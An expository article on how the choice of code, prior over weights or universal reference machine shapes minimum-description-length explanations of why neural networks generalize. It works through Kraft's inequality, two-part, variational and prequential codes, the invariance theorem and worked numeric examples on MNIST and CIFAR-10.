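# The choice of code in description-length explanations of neural network generalization

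## What is the description length of a neural network?

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it in a given code. Machine-learning researchers apply this idea to neural networks, mainly to explain why large networks predict well on data outside their training set. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples, such as pictures labelled "cat" or "truck". The network generalizes if it also labels new pictures correctly.

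Classical learning theory gives no reason to expect large neural networks to generalize. It guarantees that error on new data will stay close to training error only when the available functions are too limited to fit arbitrary labels. Large networks often have far more weights than training examples and can fit almost any labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) recounts the experiment that made this problem famous. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image dataset with random ones, and standard networks still fitted them almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks fit well and also predict well. Because the networks fit well in both cases, some other property of the trained network must explain why they generalize from the true labels.

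Suppose a sender has a set of pictures and their labels, and a receiver has only the pictures. With $K$ classes and $n$ examples, the sender can transmit the labels one by one in $n \log_2 K$ bits. This is about 166,000 bits for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Alternatively, the sender can transmit a trained network and the corrections needed to turn its predictions into the true labels. The description-length explanation of generalization holds that for real data the second message is shorter, even with the network included.

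Random labels can almost never be compressed. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, prove this by counting. There are far fewer short messages than label sequences, so most sequences have no short message. For any code agreed on beforehand, the chance of saving more than $\delta$ bits on random labels is below about $2^{-\delta}$, which is roughly one in a million for 20 bits. A network that saves thousands of bits has therefore almost certainly captured a real regularity in the labels, and a regularity can carry over to new examples from the same source. The number of weights does not directly affect this argument, but the number of bits needed to send them does, and that depends on the code.

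### Codes and priors

A code here is a rule that assigns each object a binary string from which the receiver can recover the object. No string may be the beginning of another, so the sender can join several strings without separators. Grünwald gives the strings 0, 10 and 11 as an example for three symbols in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. Replacing 11 with 01 would break this condition, because 01 begins with 0.

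The condition also limits how many objects can have short strings. A string of length $L$ begins a fraction $2^{-L}$ of all long binary strings. Since no codeword begins another, these fractions never overlap, and together they cannot exceed the whole:

$$\sum_h 2^{-L(h)} \le 1$$

This is Kraft's inequality, where $L(h)$ is the codelength of object $h$, here a network. Conversely, for any whole-number lengths that satisfy the inequality, a code with those lengths exists. A one-bit string contributes 1/2 to the sum, which can be at most 1. Once the sum reaches 1, a code can shorten one network's string only by lengthening another's.

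Probabilities obey the same kind of budget, since they sum to one. Any code therefore defines a probability distribution over networks, $P(h) = 2^{-L(h)}$ (if the code leaves some of its budget unspent, the probabilities sum to less than one). Any distribution in turn defines a code with lengths

$$L(h) = -\log_2 P(h)$$

up to rounding, which costs at most one bit per message and which the literature usually ignores. A distribution over networks that someone fixes before seeing the data is a prior. Choosing a code and choosing a prior are thus one act, at least as far as lengths go. The prior need not express anybody's belief about which network is true. But the correspondence does mean that nobody can measure the length of a network neutrally and bring in assumptions later: *any* measure of complexity that comes from a code already favours some networks, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize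 Out of Domain* (2026) makes explicit by reading such a measure directly as a prior.

Suppose there are only four networks, A to D. All four fit the training labels perfectly, so the receiver needs no corrections, but they don't all give a new picture the same label.

| Network | Label for the new picture | First prior | Codelength | Second prior | Codelength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/8 | 3 bits |
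| B | cat | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| C | dog | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| D | dog | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |

Both codes satisfy the Kraft inequality with equality. Someone who prefers the shortest description chooses network A under the first prior and predicts a cat, but chooses D under the second and predicts a dog. A uniform prior gives every network two bits, so description length doesn't decide between them. Data can still change which network is preferred. The second prior makes A's description two bits longer than D's, so if D needed more than two bits of corrections to match the data and A needed none, A would have the shorter total description. Much of the dispute over the choice of code is about how large such gaps are relative to the amount of data.

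The parties must always fix the code before they see the labels. Otherwise the sender could assign the string "1" to whatever labels turned up, and the saving would be meaningless.

### Three codes for labels and networks

In 1993, Hinton and van Camp applied the idea to network weights in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They argued that a network generalizes well if its weights contain much less information than the training labels, and proposed training networks to minimize the combined description length of the weights and corrections.

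The plainest way to compute that cost is a two-part code, in which the sender transmits the weights $\theta$ and then the labels, encoded with the network's predictions. If the network gives probability $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ to the correct label $y_i$ of input $x_i$, the total is

$$L_{\text{two-part}} = L(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The sum is the ordinary training loss of a classifier, in bits. Grünwald sees only one reasonable choice for it once the network outputs probabilities. The problem is how to encode the weights, which determines $L(\theta)$. If the sender uses the usual 32 bits for each weight, a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits. Blier and Ollivier put this at 200 times the number of bits needed to send the CIFAR-10 labels with no network at all, so the description-length explanation fails under that code.

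Shorter codes need both a prior over weights and a precision. A two-part code has to round the weights because they are real numbers, and a continuous prior assigns a density, not a probability, to each exact value, as *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out. Rounded to steps of width $t$, a weight $w$ with prior density $p(w)$ takes about $-\log_2 t - \log_2 p(w)$ bits, so halving the step adds one bit per weight. Hinton and van Camp worked this out for a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior around zero, where the number of bits grows with the square of the weight. Minimizing the total description length then amounts to weight decay, a standard training method that penalizes large squared weights, so on this reading choosing weight decay means choosing a code.

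Giving every weight the same precision wastes bits, because many weights can move a good deal before the predictions change. The variational code exploits this. The parties agree on a prior $\alpha$, and training produces a whole distribution $\beta$ over weights, wide where precision matters little and narrow where it matters a lot. The codelength is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}[D(\theta)]$$

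Here $D(\theta)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the labels given weights $\theta$, as in the second part of the two-part code, and $\mathbb{E}_{\beta}$ averages it over weights drawn from $\beta$. The other term, $\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)$, is the divergence of $\beta$ from the prior $\alpha$, which is the average of $\log_2 (\beta(\theta)/\alpha(\theta))$ over weights drawn from $\beta$.

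Hinton and van Camp use a "bits back" argument to explain why a divergence is a number of bits to send. The sender uses a supply of random bits to draw definite weights from $\beta$, then transmits them very finely under the prior, which takes a large number of bits, $-\log_2 t - \log_2 \alpha(w)$ per weight. The sender then transmits the corrections, after which the receiver has all the labels. The receiver can now rerun the same training, arrive at the same $\beta$, and work out which random bits the sender must have used to draw those weights. The receiver has therefore recovered a second message of $-\log_2 t - \log_2 \beta(w)$ bits per weight without any further transmission, so the sender may subtract those bits from the total. The step width $t$ cancels, and the average remainder is the divergence.

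For example, a weight might have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training leaves the weight as uncertain as the prior, describing it takes no bits. If the weight must have a standard deviation of 1/8 around a mean near zero, describing it takes about 2.3 bits, and at 1/16 it takes about 3.3. Less precise weights take fewer bits to describe, but they make the predictions noisier and the corrections longer, so training has to balance the length of the weights' description against the length of the corrections.

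The prequential code does without a prior over weights and never sends any. The parties agree on a learning algorithm instead. The sender encodes the first label with an untrained network. Both parties train on that example, the sender encodes the second label with the resulting network, both train again on the two examples, and so on:

$$L_{\text{preq}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_{\hat\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

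Here $\hat\theta_{i-1}$ denotes the weights the algorithm produces from the first $i-1$ examples. In practice, researchers save computation by retraining only after each block of examples. Suppose four pictures each have one of two possible labels, and the successive networks give the correct labels probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. Encoding the labels then takes 1 + 1 + 0.42 + 0.19, or about 2.6 bits, instead of 4. The code is shorter when the algorithm needs fewer examples to predict well.

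At the end the receiver holds the labels and can also reproduce the final network, so the message must somehow contain both. If the final network in the example gives every correct label a probability of 15/16, the four labels would take only about 0.4 bits to send to someone who already had the network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) takes the difference between this and the length of the whole message, 2.2 bits, as the description length of the final network. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this difference the regret and interpret it more cautiously. They note that every bit of a prequential message encodes a label, and that it takes a proof to show that the regret bounds a description length of the weights.

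All three codes assume a shared protocol, which is the information that sender and receiver both have beforehand and that the description length doesn't count. For the prequential code, Yang and colleagues list the inputs, the architecture (the layout of the network), the initial weights, the optimizer and its settings. Blier and Ollivier add a random seed, so that both parties make the same random choices in training. Hinton and van Camp fitted the mean and variance of their prior to the data and didn't count the bits needed to send those two numbers. Two numbers add little to the total, but in principle any information moved into the protocol is no longer counted.

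### Programs as descriptions

A more general approach lets the sender transmit any computer program that produces the object, instead of using a special-purpose code. In Grünwald's example, a one-line loop prints a sequence of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 throughout. But a sequence of coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the sequence itself.

To count program lengths one has to say what runs the programs. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program of any other computer if it has a suitable interpreter, and in this idealized sense every general-purpose programming language defines one. The reference machine is the universal machine in which one decides to count. With $T$ as the reference machine, the Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program $z$ that makes $T$ print $x$ and halt:

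$$K_T(x) = \min\{\,|z| : T(z) = x\,\}$$

If no valid program is the beginning of another, these lengths satisfy Kraft's inequality, so $2^{-K_T(x)}$ is again a prior. No algorithm can compute $K_T$ for every object, because some candidate programs run forever and no general test identifies them. The length of any program that prints $x$ is an upper bound on $K_T(x)$.

The description length of a network also depends on whether the program should produce the list of weights or the function that the weights compute. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the list without changing any prediction. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, work with the function. They point out that a code may use far more bits than necessary for most weight settings and still be efficient for functions, as long as at least one weight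 setting for each function has a short description.

### Where the choice enters

The prior over weights is the most visible choice. Shaw and colleagues call it "potentially arbitrary" because one can put any prior on the weights of a given architecture. Hinton and van Camp describe a network in which a few weights lie near 1 and the rest very close to 0. No single Gaussian fits both clusters, so the weights take many bits to encode under any such prior, whereas a mixture of two narrow Gaussians encodes them in very few. Even a prior that treats all weight settings alike favors some functions over others. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) notes that the architecture then supplies an implicit prior over functions, with short codes for those that occupy a large share of the weight space.

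The encoding scheme is a separate choice. It includes how finely to round the weights, whether to prune (delete) some of them and send only the rest, and whether to send weights at all or to predict the labels in sequence. Formally, a scheme that sends weights is one more prior. Pruning, for example, corresponds to a prior that gives substantial probability to weights of exactly zero. In practice, researchers pick the scheme for convenience and seldom state the prior it implies, which makes this choice easier to overlook. Blier and Ollivier accept that one network can have several encodings, some of them very long, and ask only that at least one be short. That standard is sensible for showing that a network can be compressed, but it is less helpful for deciding which of two networks is simpler, since a different scheme may suit each. Grünwald raises the same worry about two-part codes in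 general, noting that a hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, and that without some further principle the procedure is "in danger of becoming arbitrary".

When description length is measured by program length, it depends on the choice of reference machine, which amounts to a choice of programming language. A universal language can include a short built-in command that prints the weights of one particular network. That network then has a very short program in that language, even if its shortest program in Python is long. The invariance theorem bounds the difference between an object's shortest program lengths on any two universal machines by a constant that does not depend on the object, but the constant depends on the machines and can be large.

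## What does the invariance theorem guarantee, and for which codes?

Take two universal machines, $U$ and $V$, and an object $x$, such as a trained network. Because $U$ is universal, there is an interpreter for $V$ on it: a string of some length $a$ after which $U$ treats whatever follows as a program for $V$. Let $z$ be the shortest program that makes $V$ print $x$. If someone feeds $U$ the interpreter followed by $z$, then $U$ prints $x$ as well. The combined program has $a + |z|$ bits, and the shortest program for $x$ on $U$ can't be longer than that. An interpreter for $U$ on $V$, of length $b$, gives the matching bound in the other direction:

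$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + a, \qquad K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + b$$

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object on $U$ therefore differs from its complexity on $V$ by at most the larger of $a$ and $b$, which proves the theorem. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, credit the result to Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin, who found it independently in the 1960s.

The interpreter stays the same when $x$ changes, so $a$ and $b$ don't depend on $x$. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates this with LISP and Python. The shortest LISP and Python programs for any string differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the string is. The proof also works when programs can read extra data before they print, so it covers describing labels to a receiver who already has the pictures.

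The interpreter lengths $a$ and $b$ depend on the pair of machines. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, but there is no upper limit on the lengths across all possible pairs.

### When a ranking survives a change of machine

Description-length arguments usually compare networks, so what matters is whether the simpler of two networks on $U$ is also the simpler one on $V$. Suppose network F has a shorter program on $U$ than network G, by a gap of $g$ bits. A move to $V$ can lengthen F's shortest program by up to $b$ bits and shorten G's by up to $a$ bits. Therefore

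$$K_V(G) - K_V(F) \ge g - (a + b)$$

The theorem guarantees the same order on $V$ only if the gap exceeds $a + b$, though the order may still hold when the gap is smaller.

For example, let $a$ be 400 bits and $b$ be 300 bits, so that $a + b$ is 700.

| Network | Shortest program on $U$ | Possible lengths on $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| F | 10,000 bits | 9,600 to 10,300 bits |
| G | 10,600 bits | 10,200 to 10,900 bits |
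| H | 10,800 bits | 10,400 to 11,100 bits |

F is 600 bits simpler than G on $U$, but on $V$ F might need 10,300 bits and G only 10,200, which would reverse the order. F is 800 bits simpler than H on $U$, and that order cannot reverse, because F needs at most 10,300 bits on $V$ and H needs at least 10,400.

The same condition applies to the total description, which includes the corrections to the labels. The length of the corrections depends only on the network's predictions, so they add the same number of bits on both machines. Shaw and colleagues prove that the shortest total a two-part code can achieve on a dataset is the same for any two universal codes, up to a constant. But this result concerns only the length of the best description, and two networks whose totals lie within $a + b$ of each other can still rank in opposite orders on the two machines.

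### A universal machine with a chosen string built in

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example in which the constant is enormous. It starts with an ordinary universal machine, $U_{\text{nice}}$, and a string $s$ of a million coin tosses. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than a million bits prints $s$ on $U_{\text{nice}}$. A second machine, $U_{\text{bad}}$, prints $s$ if its program is the single bit 0. If its program begins with 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest as $U_{\text{nice}}$ would.

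$U_{\text{bad}}$ can compute everything that $U_{\text{nice}}$ can, so it is universal. The string $s$ now has a one-bit description, and the shortest description of every other object grows by at most one bit. The program 0 contributes 1/2 to the Kraft sum, which cannot exceed 1, so all other programs share the remaining 1/2 and each becomes one bit longer.

The invariance theorem still holds for this pair. The interpreter for $U_{\text{nice}}$ on $U_{\text{bad}}$ is the single bit 1. The interpreter for $U_{\text{bad}}$ on $U_{\text{nice}}$ has to contain $s$. By the theorem, the complexity of $s$ on $U_{\text{nice}}$, about a million bits, is at most the length of this interpreter plus one, so the interpreter is also about a million bits long. The theorem therefore does not settle any comparison between these machines in which the gap is less than about a million bits.

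The same construction works with the weights of a trained network in place of $s$. If the network fits the CIFAR-10 training labels perfectly, one bit describes all 50,000 labels. The construction works equally well for a network that has memorized random labels, so on some universal machine that network is the simplest of all. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (Delahaye and Zenil, 2008) makes the general point that for any two strings, some universal machine reverses their order of complexity.

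A slightly longer construction fixes a whole ranking of networks. There are finitely many networks of a given architecture and precision, so a codebook can list them all, with any codelengths that satisfy Kraft's inequality. If a program begins with 0, the machine looks up the network in the codebook. The machine behaves like $U_{\text{nice}}$ only if the program begins with 1 and then a fixed password longer than any string in the codebook. Every program that uses the password is longer than every program that uses the codebook, so the codebook alone determines the ranking. The machine is still universal, because the 1 and the password together serve as an interpreter for $U_{\text{nice}}$.

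In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note that universal priors can likewise take any shape on sequences of a fixed finite length. They conclude that "simplicity" looks like "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have".

A one-bit description from one of these constructions isn't good evidence that a network will generalize, because the builder of the machine needed the trained network first, and therefore the labels. Requiring the code to be fixed before anyone sees the labels rules out building a machine this way. The ranking of networks can still depend on the machine, because two people can each fix a machine in advance and rank the same two networks differently.

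The constructions also don't show that the programming languages people actually use disagree this badly. $U_{\text{bad}}$ looks contrived, and one might exclude such machines by requiring that any admissible machine and some ordinary one each have a short interpreter for the other. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) objects that one still has to choose the ordinary machine, and Müller argues that no scheme can remove the dependence on the machine completely. A network's accuracy on new pictures is the same whichever machine one uses to measure its description, so anyone who explains the accuracy by the shortness of the description needs a reason for using that machine other than its universality.

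### Whether more data removes the dependence

The usual defence is that the choice of machine matters less as the data grow. Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly debated this for Solomonoff prediction, which predicts the next symbol of a sequence by averaging over all programs, giving a program of length $L$ the weight $2^{-L}$. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts two machines. On the "natural" machine, a string of zeros is simpler than a string that starts with zeros and continues with ones, while on the "gruesome" machine it is more complex. After a run of zeros, another zero is therefore more probable under the natural machine, and a one is more probable under the gruesome machine.

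*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts that such disagreements occur for short sequences. For any short sequence and any finite continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. But as the sequence gets longer, the predictions stop depending on the machine.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) bounds how much the choice of machine can increase total prediction loss. Suppose two people predict the same sequence, one with machine $U$ and the other with machine $V$, and each incurs a loss of $-\log_2 p$ bits on each symbol, where $p$ is the probability they gave the correct symbol. Over the whole sequence, however long, the first person's total loss exceeds the second's by at most $a$ bits, where $a$ is the length of the interpreter for $V$ on $U$.

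If $a$ is 1,000 bits, the average excess over a million symbols is at most 0.001 bits per symbol, which is negligible. Over 100 symbols, the bound is 10 bits per symbol, which is useless for a task like CIFAR-10, where guessing uniformly among the ten classes takes only 3.3 bits per label. The bound also limits only the total excess, which may fall on any of the predictions, including the next one.

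The defence therefore holds in the limit, but a network's training set is finite. Whether it is large enough for the defence to hold depends on the length of the interpreters between realistic machines.

### Codes that are not universal

The proof of the theorem needs an interpreter that accepts the other machine's program unchanged. Without one, the theorem may not apply even to a machine that can compute every computable function. Bédard describes a machine that can run every program of every other machine, but only if the user first rewrites the program as a string of ones whose length encodes it. A 20-bit program then becomes more than a million ones, and each further bit doubles that number, so no constant can bound the difference in length between the two programs.

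It is also not enough for a code to be able to describe every object, which is an even weaker condition. Young proves this with a machine that copies its program to the output. This machine can print any string, but it needs $n$ bits to print $n$ zeros. A second machine, which prints zeros whatever its program is, needs zero bits for the same string. The difference is $n$ bits, which exceeds any constant once $n$ is large enough.

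The ordinary 32-bit code for weights works like the copying machine. Its decoder turns each block of 32 bits into one weight, and no string at the start of the message makes it behave like a different decoder. The proof of the invariance theorem requires such a string, the interpreter, so it doesn't apply to this code.

The same is true of any code that encodes each weight separately under one fixed prior. If the prior allows at least two values, one of them has a probability of at most 1/2 and takes at least one bit to encode. A network whose $m$ weights all have this value then takes at least $m$ bits. A short program on a universal machine can print the value $m$ times, and the program's length grows only about as fast as $\log_2 m$.

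Two such codes can also differ from each other by any amount. If all the weights of a network lie on 16 evenly spaced levels, a code that uses 4 bits per weight encodes exactly the same network as the 32-bit code.

| Number of weights | At 32 bits each | At 4 bits each | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32 million bits | 4 million bits | 28 million bits |
| 10 million | 320 million bits | 40 million bits | 280 million bits |
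| 100 million | 3.2 billion bits | 400 million bits | 2.8 billion bits |

The difference is 28 bits per weight, so it grows without limit as the number of weights increases. For a million weights, it is about 170 times the length of the CIFAR-10 training labels. If the weights don't lie on the 16 levels, the 4-bit code can't encode them, so the sender has to round them first, which usually makes the corrections longer.

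Published figures also differ greatly. Blier and Ollivier list more than 428 million bits for the 32-bit weights of a CIFAR-10 network, and more than 14 million for a compressed network with about the same test accuracy.

Changing the precision of the weights can reverse a preference between networks. Suppose a small network has 10,000 weights and needs 100,000 bits of corrections on CIFAR-10, while a larger one has 12,000 weights and needs only 60,000 bits. Again, all weights lie on the 16 levels. At 32 bits per weight, the small network has the shorter total, 420,000 bits against 444,000. At 4 bits per weight, the larger network does, with 108,000 bits against 140,000. Both networks compress the labels, which take 166,000 bits uncompressed, at 4 bits per weight, but neither does at 32.

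Priors with different shapes lead to the same problem. A Laplace prior has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and under it the code length of a weight grows with the weight's absolute value instead of its square. The table below gives code lengths under the two priors when both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the sender rounds to the same fine step. It leaves out the bits for the rounding precision, which are equal for both.

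| Size of weight | Gaussian prior | Laplace prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 2 | 4.21 bits | 4.58 bits |
| 3 | 7.82 bits | 6.62 bits |

The Gaussian and Laplace codes can disagree about which of two networks is simpler, even when both networks have a million weights. In the first network, every weight has size 2. In the second, half are 0 and half have size 3. The Gaussian code gives the first network 4.21 million bits and the second 4.57 million, so the first is simpler by about 360,000 bits. The Laplace code gives them 4.58 and 3.56 million bits, so the second is simpler by about a million bits. Both gaps double if the networks have twice as many weights in the same proportions. For universal machines, a gap larger than $a + b$ under one machine guarantees the same ranking under the other, but no constant gives that guarantee for these two codes.

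Shaw and colleagues describe the earlier codes for weights as different measures of length, each capturing some regularities and missing others. For a two-part code to be universal, they require that every computable function be computed by some setting of the weights, and that at least one such setting have a codelength within a constant of the function's Kolmogorov complexity. No network of fixed size can compute every function, so they approach this condition with families of increasingly large transformers.

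One direction of the invariance theorem holds for ordinary weight codes. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff prove it for any code with a computable decoder, even one that isn't universal. A universal machine can run the decoder, so an object's Kolmogorov complexity is at most its codelength plus the length of a program for the decoder. Each weight code therefore gives an upper bound on the network's complexity, up to a constant, but upper bounds can't rank networks by complexity. If a code uses 4 million bits for one network and 5 million for another, the second may still have the shorter program.

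The practical advantage of non-universal codes is that their lengths are computable. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT²C²*, gave up universality for this reason when they designed a language for the patterns that people notice in binary sequences. The language can print any sequence, and an algorithm can find the shortest description of each. But it is too weak to exploit the rule behind the binary digits of π, whereas a universal language can print the first $n$ digits with a program of about $\log_2 n$ bits.

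Adding one bit to the start of any weight code makes it formally universal. If the bit is 0, the weights follow in the ordinary code, and if it is 1, a program that prints the weights follows. Any two codes extended this way differ by at most a constant on every network, as the invariance theorem requires. But no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so a researcher who doesn't know a short one will report the ordinary length plus one bit. For the network with a million weights, one researcher would report 32,000,001 bits and another 4,000,001.

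## How large are the constants beside real datasets?

The invariance theorem helps with a real dataset only if the interpreters between machines are short compared with the codelengths involved. In 1965 Kolmogorov estimated that the choice of machine would change the complexity by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. In the same passage, which Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, he doubted that anyone could single out one universal machine without being arbitrary, but concluded that with differences this small, the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is, for practical purposes, a definite number. The novel has about three million characters, which take six million bits at two bits per character, so a disagreement of 600 bits is 0.01% of the total.

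Image labels are much shorter. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images in ten classes, so its labels take $60{,}000 \times \log_2 10$, or about 199,000 bits (25 kilobytes), without a model. Those of CIFAR-10 take 166,000 bits (21 kilobytes). Blier and Ollivier used a prequential code with a single network to compress the MNIST labels to 4,100 bits, or about 512 bytes. A constant of a few hundred bits is 5 to 10 percent of that message, and one of tens of thousands of bits is several times its length. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, later improved on such figures by large margins for a set of image datasets that includes MNIST, which makes a fixed constant matter even more.

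### Interpreters that people have written

*Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) presents a language designed for measuring program length. Lambda calculus is a small formal language in which everything is a function, and Tromp's version writes each function as a string of bits. An interpreter for this language, written in the language itself, takes 210 bits. A complete universal machine took 236 bits in 2006, and Tromp's later page *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives one of 232 bits.

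| Language to interpret | Language of the interpreter | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic, a relative of lambda calculus with two built-in functions | Binary lambda calculus | 124 bits |
| Binary lambda calculus | Itself | 210 bits |
| Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions | Binary lambda calculus, byte version | 829 bits |
| Brainfuck | Itself | 1,269 bits |
| Binary lambda calculus | Machine code for an ordinary Linux computer | 3,064 bits |
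| Binary lambda calculus | C | 5,200 bits |
| Turing machines, in Roger Penrose's encoding | Itself | 5,495 bits |

The machine-code figure comes from *Lambda Calculus in 383 Bytes* (Justine, 2022). The C figure comes from a 650-byte program on the website of the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C code.

The self-interpreters in the table indicate how concisely a language can express an interpreter. They are not invariance constants for any pair of machines, because a machine needs no interpreter for itself. The other rows do bound a constant, but in only one direction. Tromp gives the 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck but leaves the reverse, an interpreter for binary lambda calculus written in Brainfuck, as an exercise for the reader. The lengths in the two directions can be very different. An interpreter for a tiny language takes little C, whereas an interpreter for C written in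 a tiny language has to handle every feature of C. Both lengths count towards the sum $a + b$, and the theorem guarantees a ranking only when the gap exceeds that sum.

All these lengths are also upper bounds on the constants, because someone may find a shorter interpreter. A long interpreter therefore doesn't prove that a constant is large.

Some small languages have no constant at all, because their syntax wastes bits. Stay shows this in *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* for Iota, a language with two symbols. An Iota program has to form a complete tree, so adding two bits multiplies the number of possible programs by slightly less than four, and the total shortfall grows with the length of the program. Writing a network's weights into a source file as decimal digits has the same problem. Each digit takes eight bits as text but carries only 3.3 bits of information, so a million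 bits of weights become 2.4 million. To avoid this, a language has to let a program carry raw bits alongside its text.

### What an algorithm costs in LISP

Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory, built such a language from LISP. He wrote out the programs that appear in proofs and counted their bits. In Chaitin (1994), *The Limits of Mathematics*, describing two objects together takes at most 56 bits more than the sum of their separate complexities. The complexity of an $n$-bit string is at most $2n + 140$ bits, and also at most $n + 441$ bits plus the complexity of the number $n$.

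More elaborate theorems have larger constants. *An Invitation to Algorithmic Information Theory* (Chaitin, 1996) shows that a system of axioms with a complexity of $N$ bits can determine at most $N + 15{,}328$ bits of the halting probability, the chance that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. A program that fills about one page accounts for 7,328 bits of the constant.

These numbers are not invariance constants either, because none of them compares two machines. They are useful here because they give the length of an algorithm in a language that people can actually program in. One page of code in that language is nearly twice as long as the MNIST message.

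Chaitin revised his LISP several times, and the constants changed with it. The table adds figures from his *A New Version of Algorithmic Information Theory* and from *The Limits of Mathematics* (Chaitin, 1995), a tutorial version of the 1994 text.

| Dialect | Constant for a pair of objects | Constant for the halting probability |
|---|---|---|
| One-character names, parentheses left out | 56 bits | 2,933 bits |
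| One-character names, parentheses counted | 140 bits | 7,581 bits |
| Full names | 432 bits | 16,400 bits |

In all three dialects, the algorithm for a pair of objects reads and runs one program, reads and runs another, and joins the results. The program has eight characters of seven bits each without its parentheses, and 20 characters with them. The last dialect spells out the command names and uses eight bits per character. Spelling and punctuation alone change the constant by a factor of almost eight.

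### What the MNIST message leaves out

Blier and Ollivier's 4,100 bits encode the labels. To decode them, the receiver must already have the rest of the shared protocol:

- the 60,000 images, which take about 376 million bits uncompressed, and their order
- the architecture, with eight convolutional layers of 32 to 256 filters, pooling after every second layer, and two further layers of 256 units
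- the training procedure, including the optimizer (Adam, with a learning rate of 0.001), the random disabling of units during training, and a rule for when to stop
- the retraining schedule, which starts after 8 labels and doubles up to 32,768
- the random seed
- the programming language, the libraries, and arithmetic that reproduces the sender's weights exactly

The description length can reasonably leave out the images, since the question is how well a network predicts labels from them. Blier and Ollivier note that a few numbers, such as the learning rate, would take few bits to send. The software would take many more. At 80 characters to a line, 512 bytes is between six and seven lines of code, and most training scripts are longer than that, even when they rely entirely on a library.

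*Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki, 2024) counts the architecture, initialization, optimizer and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the inputs) as part of the model's description. It gives the combined length of the Python source code, framework libraries and supporting code as an upper bound on the length of that description. This bound is very loose because an installed deep-learning framework takes up hundreds of megabytes, or billions of bits, and most of it is code that a given experiment never runs.

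None of this adds to the length of a prequential message, which includes no penalty for the complexity of the model, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out. The bound that Yang and colleagues prove has the same limitation. It doesn't add a penalty for a more elaborate algorithm, because it measures the description length of the trained weights against the distribution of weights that the algorithm tends to produce.

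The network still compresses the MNIST labels if the description includes a short program, but not if it includes a long one. Before any program is counted, the network saves 195,000 bits, or 24 kilobytes. A self-contained training program of 300 lines, at 30 characters a line, would take 72,000 bits as plain text and leave a saving of 123,000. The interpreter for Chaitin's LISP took 1,000 lines of C, which at the same rate is 240,000 bits, more than the whole saving. (He needed only 300 lines in Mathematica, where more is built in.)

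### When shared code cancels

For most comparisons, the problem is smaller than these figures suggest. The invariance constant is a worst case. Programs for ordinary tasks need much the same routines in two ordinary languages, so their lengths may differ by far less. Tromp compares a 167-bit program in binary lambda calculus that marks which numbers are prime with a 23-byte (184-bit) expression in the widely used language Haskell that lists the primes. The two differ by only 17 bits, although an interpreter for all of Haskell would be vastly longer.

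Code shared by two descriptions also cancels when we compare their lengths. Suppose two networks use the same library, of length $\ell$, and the rest of their descriptions, including the corrections to the labels, take $f$ and $g$ bits. The totals are $\ell + f$ and $\ell + g$, so they differ by $f - g$ however long the library is. Using another language may change $\ell$ enormously but barely change $f - g$.

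Bornschein, Li and Hutter superimposed three MNIST digits in each image, one red, one green and one blue, and always used the red digit as the label. They trained three versions of a small convolutional network on 100,000 such images. One version received only the red channel, one received red and green, and one received all three. Accuracy on held-out images did not clearly favor any version. The prequential code was about 300 nats (433 bits) shorter with the red-only version, because the other two predicted less well when they had seen few examples.

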